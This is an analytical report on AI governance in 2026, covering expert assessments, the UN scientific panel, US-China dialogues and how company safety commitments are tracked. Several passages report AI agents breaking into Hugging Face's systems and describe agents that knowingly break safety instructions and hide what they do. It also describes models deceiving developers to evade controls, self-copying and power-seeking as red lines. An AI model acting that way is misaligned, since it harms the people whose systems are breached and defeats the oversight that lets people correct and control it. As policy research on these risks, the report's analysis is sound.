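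The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio said this was because those risks were the most uncertain, and to avoid overlapping with the UN panel's work. Governments, meanwhile, were broadening their agendas.

The International AI Safety Report depends more on Britain than on any other government, because Britain's AI Security Institute provides most of its secretariat. The rest of the staff work at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. If a British minister lost interest, the team would have to find another home quickly. So far that hasn't happened, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, used a foreword to the 2026 edition to promise continued support for international scientific work.

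Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the report's 2025 edition. The 2026 list has 29 countries, including China but not the United States. The report therefore lost the official backing of the country where most frontier developers are based, although American companies still reviewed the drafts and researchers at American universities helped to write them.

India's example shows that endorsing the report may commit a government to very little. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, also wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. He commended thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take a given precaution if a model turns out to have a given ability. Later that month his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration contained neither idea.

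### The Singapore Consensus

An assessment can also give researchers a starting point for their own plans. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore with the support of its government. They used the first *International AI Safety Report* as the basis for the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May. Participants came from leading AI companies and from universities in both the US and China, at a time when the two governments were not talking to each other about AI risk.

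The document sorts technical research into three areas: measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause (risk assessment), building systems that are trustworthy from the start (development), and monitoring systems after release and intervening when they misbehave (control). The participants wanted work in all three because any one safeguard may fail. They also argued that rival companies and countries could share some kinds of safety research without giving up an advantage, since an accident in one place may hurt everyone.

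The *Singapore Consensus* is a research agenda, so it is more relevant to funding bodies and laboratories than to foreign ministries. Governments can welcome a list of priorities without acting on it. A funder changing what it pays for would be better evidence of influence, though even then the researchers may have listed work they already hoped to do.

### The UN scientific panel

The General Assembly gave its panel a broader subject and a larger audience. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

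Outside groups had tried to influence this design. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the panel publish an annual report in time for the Global Dialogue, with occasional special reports on pressing topics. The final resolution provides for both, but the UN and the Oxford group seem to have reached these ideas independently. The UN's first draft had already asked the panel to present its findings to the Dialogue, and special reports are not an unusual idea. The Assembly also did not create the advisory council that the Oxford group had proposed to review the annual report.

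The panel had only three months to write the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened, and promised a comprehensive report in 2027.

On frontier AI, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will obey their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. It also covered jobs, farming, child safety and languages. In one example involving Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health minister in a poor country may find that error a more persuasive reason to care about testing than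 any warning about AI escaping human control.

The panel acknowledged that it could not say how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic, and that it had found little evidence about which governance measures work in practice.

#### Why the panel makes no recommendations

The resolution asks for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the co-chairs were happy to comply. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. There is a good case for leaving recommendations out, because the panel includes experts from the US, China, Russia and Iran, who would have found it much harder to agree on what governments should do.

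The panel still came close to giving advice. It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists, a conclusion that suits the UN, which set up the panel. Ressa told the UN's news service that "the cost of waiting is rising", in an interview that appears in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). At the launch, Guterres said, "my message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's formal neutrality will do little to reassure a government that suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI.

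Recommendations might not have helped much in any case, because the panel has no direct route into negotiations. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the safety part of the Global Dialogue in July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complained that scientists and diplomats were working separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They asked for a formal channel before the Dialogue meets again in May.

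#### The thematic briefs

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. In July it expected to write about the environment, child safety and governance measures, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it chose that incident for its first brief. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September, two days before the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI.

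The panel argued that three conditions together could lead to a loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, can pursue that goal, and is in an environment that allows it to. Researchers had long warned about this combination, and the panel concluded that all three had been present in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

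This is the best example so far of what a standing panel can do. When governments wanted an explanation of an alarming event, the experts were already in place, while a newly commissioned group would still have been choosing its members. But working quickly meant less checking. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one in an unedited version.

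UNIN's later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, dated 20 November 2026 in a UN library entry, summarises the panel's advice that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. China had asked the panel in February to make capacity-building a core issue, and governments had ranked it first in the Global Dialogue's consultation. The brief also reports that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

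### The dispute over the panel's independence

A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its July report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it on the website Tech Policy Press. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that outsiders had no way to check whether the panel was independent, but they did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

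Much of their argument is about money and personal interests. The panel named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It did not give the amounts or any conditions. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep doing so, but the July report contained no individual declarations. The omission matters because, by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

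Tucker and colleagues also objected to how the panel reached its findings. The Assembly wanted to know where scientists disagree, but the panel presented a "broad consensus" and said only that members need not endorse every point. It warned that companies assess their own models, but relied heavily on evidence from those companies and organisations close to them. It also gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the harms of existing systems, without explaining how it set these priorities. The critics noted that the priorities matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

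The complaint about priorities is partly a matter of taste, since the July report says a good deal about children, languages and inequality. The incident at Hugging Face also made the attention to AI agents look wiser than it had seemed in early July. But guessing well doesn't replace having a method for setting priorities, and the panel could easily have published its reasons. The objection about conflicts of interest is stronger still, because the remedy is easy to adopt and other scientific bodies already use it.

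The critics also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do with the IPCC's summary. The panel has a fairly good answer to this. It stated in July that it had full discretion over the content, and that the people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University only on administration. The press release for the September brief added that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The release did not mention the critics or answer their questions about donors and declarations.

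Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Ties to an investor are not payments from a company, and they do not show that anyone changed a finding. If the panel had published its members' declarations of interest in July, readers could have judged those ties for themselves.

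The Umeå group was open to the idea of a panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended one, and Dignum and colleagues had offered suggestions for it in *Submission to the United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025). Salvaggio raised a different objection in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), arguing that the panel's account of AI hides the people responsible for it.

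Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish its method, keep records of its discussions, report disagreements openly, set up a committee on conflicts of interest, and use pooled funding with a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The British government had requested some of this in February, when its representative urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to make the rules public. Oweke explains that the panel began without such rules because governments could not agree on detailed procedures. They passed a vague resolution and left the members to work out the rest.

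### Where the reports turn up in decisions

A citation shows only that somebody knew about a report, so evidence that they used it has to come from a borrowed detail, such as a definition or category.

The clearest borrowing is between the two assessments. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. The UN panel adopted the phrase and cited their report, but its summary emphasized the danger of waiting and left out the danger of acting too soon. This shows that the report was used, but by other scientists rather than by governments. Bengio leads both projects, and two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the other report. Specialists at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe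 saw growing international agreement about AI risks and gave both reports some of the credit. The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources and people.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is a more promising case because it binds companies. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
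- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

Lawmakers credited a group of experts that the governor had convened. Those experts had drawn on the *International AI Safety Report* when they divided AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The law's four incident categories don't follow that division, and the concerns behind them were already common among AI safety researchers, so the report influenced the categories indirectly at most.

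The link is weaker in China. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is non-binding guidance. It covers several of the same dangers as the international report, including loss of control and help with weapons, but groups them differently, into risks inherent in the technology, risks from its application and wider knock-on effects. This overlap does not show that the drafters used the report or even had it in mind, because China had already signed a warning about some of these dangers at Bletchley and Chinese researchers have studied them for years.

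The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese think tank, cited the *International AI Safety Report* in an essay on US-China relations published on 13 May 2026, the day President Trump's visit to China began. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the essay cited the report for the claims that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue. The essay gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. During the visit, the two presidents agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI.

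CICIR only mentioned the report, to support a general statement it could have made anyway. Its essay appeared on the day the visit began, so it can hardly have shaped the preparations. The mention does suggest that the report is respectable enough in Beijing for a foreign-policy institute to quote it in public, which may not have been true of a paper by an American think tank.

The United States is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that scientific assessments drive government decisions. In 2026 its government went further than most in intervening against particular frontier models, although it had no nominee on one of these expert panels and had voted against appointing the other. Its decisions did not depend on supporting either assessment, though officials may have read the reports or learned from people who had.

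## What do unofficial dialogues achieve when governments are not talking?

Military AI is outside the UN scientific panel's mandate, so the panel can't help the United States and China with one of the more frightening questions about AI, which is how each would use it in a crisis. After a difficult meeting in May 2024, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risk for about two years. Experts and former officials from both countries kept meeting, and the two presidents later agreed on several things that such people had already suggested. The unofficial talks probably preserved useful ideas and contacts in the meantime, but it is much harder to show that they changed either government's mind.

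### How a Track II dialogue works

Diplomats call formal talks between governments Track 1. A Track 2 dialogue is a regular series of talks between experts and former officials from different countries who do not speak for their governments. It becomes a Track 1.5 dialogue if serving officials also take part unofficially. These officials can report the arguments directly to their ministries, but they are probably more guarded than academics because the other side may mistake a passing thought for policy.

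Organisers look for people who know the subject and whose calls officials still answer. Retired generals and ambassadors often meet both requirements and also know which ideas a ministry would reject at once.

Governments tolerate these talks largely because they can disown the results. In *From Geneva*, a podcast for Brookings, Hass and Edelman (2026), who both once worked in the US government, discuss their seven years in one such dialogue. Edelman explains that participants explore where policies might overlap and leave governments with "total deniability". Suppose a Chinese scholar suggests that neither China nor the US should let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Beijing can watch the reaction and then adopt the idea or ignore it. If a diplomat said the same thing in formal talks, the Americans might treat it as an offer and ask what China wanted in return.

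Participants pass ideas on by writing summaries for ministries, briefing former colleagues or publishing articles. A government may pick up part of a proposal years later without saying where it came from.

Talking to a rival also carries risks. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief for the think tank IAPS, Guest and Williams (2024) worry that participants might help the other country build more dangerous systems, or reveal how advanced their own country's systems are. Even a safety technique can help a rival. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it easier to control but also more useful, including for military purposes. Guest and Williams therefore recommend safer subjects, such as how companies should assess risks before releasing a model, what each country has learned from regulating AI, and how an AI accident might happen.

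### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In 2019 Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, started it. The teams met for a day in Beijing that October and for another in Munich in February 2020, then moved online because of the pandemic. They kept their discussions confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, described four main topics:

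- whether some targets or places should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons;
- how human oversight, and limits on the amount of force, could prevent a conflict from escalating by accident;
- whether countries should restrict the data they use to train these weapons, or promise not to corrupt each other's data;
- what the US and China should do to build international norms.

Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". A government could accept both principles without changing anything. The Chinese team also made the more specific suggestion of grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to make clearer what role humans still had.

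Xiao and Zhu (2024), who both work with CISS, report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams held two dialogues a year even when relations between the countries were at their worst. The in-person meetings took place in third countries. Because there were few real cases of AI in combat to study, the teams invented scenarios covering autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders on the battlefield.

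A working group on terminology agreed on 25 terms, but the teams still disagreed about how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence". This matters because two governments can't usefully promise to limit autonomous weapons if they have different weapons in mind. At the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries of a glossary for publication. They compared the definitions each government's agencies had published and did not try to negotiate a compromise.

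The two institutes also invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so both governments could follow the discussions without endorsing them. The presence of observers made the project close to Track 1.5, although its participants call it Track II. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, provided funding.

### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement

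On 15 November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024), by Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, recommended that the governments choose a few concrete, manageable issues, and warned that they might otherwise create another forum for airing grievances. In February 2024 Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested opening the dialogue with a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. He told Axios for *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024) that this was "not a huge sacrifice" but would be a meaningful symbol.

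The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had already reached the same view by April 2024, when Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, by Hass and Colin Kahl, reported that both sides wanted humans to control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. Hass and Kahl hoped the official talks would also cover other military uses of AI, cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, help with dangerous pathogens, and deepfakes.

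Officials met in Geneva on 14 May. *Keeping the genie bottled*, by two Chinese scholars (Sun and Zhang, 2024), described the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". American accounts are more critical. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that the meeting produced no meaningful progress. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the problems to a mismatch between political and technical representatives. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because neither side had done the diplomatic preparation and they arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

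Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) describes this as the presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser, so he has an interest in how the statement is regarded. In July 2024, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) had called a formal pact on humans in nuclear command "highly implausible". The Lima statement fell short of that, since it gave neither country a way to check what the other was doing.

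The unofficial teams reached their understanding months before their governments did, but the US had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Before the Geneva meeting, GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* quoted two analysts who thought that China already agreed. They pointed to a speech in which its UN ambassador had said that weapon systems should be under human control "at all times". One doubted that Beijing would make the promise explicit, because the US refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

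If the analysts were right, the difficulty in 2024 was getting the two governments to state jointly what each already believed. The Track II teams may have helped by making each side more confident that the other would agree. But the official channel probably mattered too. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* mentions a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, and AI Safety in China credits the Geneva meeting with leading to the November agreement, so that meeting may have been a necessary step even if it was badly run.

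### Two years of unofficial talks

The Lima statement didn't lead to another round of formal talks on AI risk. Biden left office two months later, and the Trump administration took more than a year to revive the official channel. Unofficial talks between experts continued throughout. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, has counted twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk.

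The number shows that people kept meeting, but not that the meetings were useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes a better argument by looking at how the US shared permissive action links during the Cold War. These are locks that help prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches. RAND credits part of the success with the Soviet Union to earlier engagement between the two countries. Cooperation with China and Pakistan was harder because there had been less engagement with them beforehand, even though other circumstances favoured sharing. This suggests that contacts made in a quiet period can be valuable later, although the lesson may not apply to purely unofficial contacts.

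While the governments were not talking, some Chinese experts called for official talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the governments to revive their dialogue. A month later at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, who had helped found the Brookings–Tsinghua project, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

### How official talks resumed

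The US and Chinese governments decided to talk again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The US Treasury prepared the trip. Its officials said beforehand that the presidents would discuss AI threats from "nonstate actors", Hass and Chan reported in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the new talks should stop powerful models from spreading to such groups. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, urged both countries before the summit to "check brakes before setting off", and seemed to want a broader discussion of safety.

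Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they seem to have begun after about four months. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

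*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one kept the usual term. They also differ on timing, with the White House promising another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promising one "in November".

Expectations for that round were fairly modest. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Sheehan thought it would be worthwhile just to turn the talks into a regular, structured dialogue. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, wanted the governments to start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and expand the arrangement over time. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model because the countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary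 data. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports all three views.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, published a more ambitious list of subjects for the US–China AI dialogue after speaking to people on both sides, including a central participant in Track II talks. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested that the governments define "major risk" and "serious loss of control", then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. It also said that the policy window was open, which is Kingdon's term, though the writer may not have had him in mind.

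On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, no one had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

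It isn't clear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their meeting was not a session of the new dialogue. On 24 November the law scholar Gilad Abiri, in a Chinese-language article for Caixin (2026), still described the next exchange as set for that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round had happened or published any results.

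After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he described the promise both as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as human involvement before any "major military operation" begins. The second version would leave many smaller decisions to machines. Trump also opposed global rules for AI at the summit, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

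### How closely the agreements matched the proposals

Experts had publicly proposed something similar before each of the agreements.

| What the governments agreed | An earlier proposal | Another reason they might have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The Brookings–Tsinghua teams shared this view by April 2024 (Hass and Kahl) | Both governments probably believed it already |
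| May 2026: official AI talks should resume | Zhao Hai asked for this in January 2026 (AI Safety in China) | Both governments feared cyberattacks by non-state groups |
| September 2026: a channel for AI incidents | Xiao Qian proposed one on 12 May 2026 (AI Safety in China) | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| November 2026: humans should take part in military decisions | The Brookings–Tsinghua teams wanted human oversight of AI weapons in 2020 (Fu and Allen) | The principle was a natural extension of the 2024 statement |

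The incident channel is the most interesting match because it is a practical arrangement, not just a principle. Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and, on the eve of Trump's visit to Beijing, named four narrower tasks: exchanges on how to test models for safety, joint or parallel exercises, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao worried that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. By November the governments had agreed to set up the channel, and Bessent expected exchanges on testing.

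Two out of four is a good record, but Xiao had deliberately picked subjects on which the countries' interests already overlapped. A well-informed forecaster with no influence might have written the same list. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, also proposed incident reporting and crisis communication that week. Governments have used hotlines to avoid accidental wars since the 1960s.

Other proposals went further than the governments did. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted to extend the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, and to agree on more detailed limits for AI in nuclear command systems. The agreements announced in September contained neither. This suggests that the governments took up the ideas that were easiest for them to accept.

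### Scientists who issue joint statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more public than the work of the Brookings–Tsinghua teams, who relied on discretion. Prominent scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and then publish a statement under their own names. They hope governments will find it hard to ignore a joint warning from eminent people in rival countries. The dialogues began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and follow a tradition that includes the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons.

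At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others proposed five "red lines". No AI system, whoever built it, should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- give people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
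- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The scientists wanted governments to register the most powerful models and the training runs that produce them, so that officials would know what developers in their countries were building. Some people from companies also signed the statement. Guest and Williams consider this notable because few leaders of Chinese AI companies had spoken publicly about catastrophic risks.

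Two months later, ministers in Seoul included weapons, deception and unauthorised self-copying in their own description of severe risks. Their description closely resembles the red lines, but AI researchers had discussed these dangers for years, so the ministers could have heard about them elsewhere. China, whose scientists had helped write the red lines, did not sign the ministers' statement.

In September 2024 the scientists met in Venice and asked for agreements between national authorities on incident reporting, among other things. That was two years before the US and China announced their channel, and well before Xiao's list. The idea therefore looks more like something many experts had come to regard as obvious than the achievement of any one dialogue.

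Red lines are easier to publish than to apply. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they came close to the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks, but whether they crossed it depends on how much harm counts as serious, which the statement did not define. Someone still has to set the thresholds, decide who investigates and determine what happens to a developer whose system crosses a line. That work is slow, and a public declaration is not well suited to it.

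### The sceptics' case and the participants' reply

Experts in unofficial dialogues can't commit their governments to anything. Fu and Allen acknowledged in 2020 that their teams' shared understandings did not necessarily reflect their governments' views. At the Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan stressed that Chinese engagement needs a "green light from the top". An American may therefore spend years persuading a Chinese professor who has no power to act.

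Guest and Williams mention a more political objection from some American policymakers, who complain that the US has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. This applies more to official talks, which China can postpone when it is displeased, but better preparation won't reassure a reader who thinks the concessions are too great.

The success of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is hard to judge independently, because the detailed accounts come from people who organised or joined it and outsiders can't read the confidential summaries. The participants have been fairly candid, and Xiao and Zhu admit that discussions progressed "haltingly" as trust declined. But people who have given years to a project are unlikely to conclude that it was a waste of time. Deniability makes Track II talks useful, but it also hides the best evidence that they work, because an official who borrows an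 idea from a meeting has good reason not to mention it.

The 2024 Geneva meeting is the strongest reason to doubt that unofficial dialogues prepare governments for official talks. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had met nine times, kept both governments informed and published advice on what the officials should discuss. The officials still arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for. Either the teams' work did not reach the right people, or it could not replace diplomats agreeing on an agenda beforehand.

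Hass replies that progress in these dialogues is "jagged". In his experience, several meetings can pass with no apparent result before things suddenly improve, and he expects official talks to follow the same pattern. He may well be right, since the nuclear statement came only six months after the meeting he called shambolic. But his argument is weak evidence that the dialogues work, because people could use it to excuse any number of bad meetings as long as a good one might follow.

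Edelman's reply is stronger. He says serving officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue, and depend on outsiders to work out some of the options. Two presidents could announce the incident channel in a sentence, for example, but somebody has to decide which failures deserve an alert and make sure the English and Chinese words for them mean the same thing. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have worked on similar problems since 2019, mostly for weapons. If the governments adopted one of the teams' definitions, or something like the five-level scale for autonomy, that would be much better evidence of influence than another general promise about human control.

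## Who follows up on promises once a summit ends?

The United States and China have at least agreed to meet again, so each can ask what the other has done. The AI summit series has no such arrangement for promises made at its meetings. It has no permanent secretariat, and each host puts together its own team, chooses its own agenda and may ignore promises made at the previous summit. Outside groups have taken on the job of checking whether promises were kept. They have established fairly well which companies kept their word, but there is much less evidence that the checking made anyone behave better.

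### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it would manage severe risks, before the summit in France opened on 10 February 2025.

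The text, which is archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe what a company should do about risk:

- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before it deploys them;
- set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds;
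- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all.

The companies also promised to keep improving these methods, to give staff the responsibility and resources to apply them, and to tell the public about their progress. Under Paragraph VIII, which later caused trouble for Google, they were expected to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks.

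The commitments leave companies a lot of room. Companies have to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", they may withhold some sensitive commercial information, and they may change their approach later if they publish their reasons. The text does not define deployment, set a deadline for reports on individual models or include any penalty. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

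### The count after the deadline

The Midas Project, an American watchdog, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker on the day of the deadline and publicised the findings nine days later. It compared each company's public policies with the components of the promise and gave each a letter grade. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks the tracker's results down into six companies that had complied fully, four that had complied partly and six that had fallen short.

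A company could comply fully and still get a mediocre grade, because a framework may contain every required part without being good. The Midas Project complained that all the companies' risk thresholds were vague, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. Its grades are one group's opinion, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The ITU, a UN agency, included the small watchdog's count in a report on AI governance, a modest success in getting the problem noticed.

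The companies that had published nothing seem to have been slow to catch up. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, ten of them among the original sixteen signatories. The six original signatories it does not list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. If the four partly compliant companies had all published something by February, the number of original signatories with a framework did not grow in ten months. The tracker may still have encouraged some companies to improve the frameworks they had.

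### How the AI Safety Index grades a company

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on much more than their Seoul promises. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in up to six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

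One of the 37 indicators is compliance with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Mistral's entry in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows how a broken promise affects a grade:

1. The staff recorded that Mistral had signed the commitments.
2. They looked for its safety framework and found that it had not published one, almost sixteen months after the deadline.
3. For companies with a framework, they also noted how much of it was in use. Mistral had nothing to put into use, and it did not answer the survey.
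4. The experts considered this alongside nine other indicators of information sharing, and gave Mistral a D- in that area.
5. The missing framework also counted against Mistral in the area of safety frameworks, where it got an F.
6. Mistral's average across all six areas was 0.33, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. This was the lowest score of the nine.

Nobody outside the institute can work out how much the broken promise lowered Mistral's grades, because the experts chose their own weights for the indicators and their individual grades are confidential. The effect can't have been large, because DeepSeek, which never signed the commitments and has no framework either, got the same grades as Mistral in both areas. The institute also says that companies without a framework got a little credit for signing relevant safety commitments. A company that doesn't intend to write a framework therefore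 loses nothing in the index by promising one.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework published by June 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not graded | 0.87 |
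| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not graded | 0.33 |

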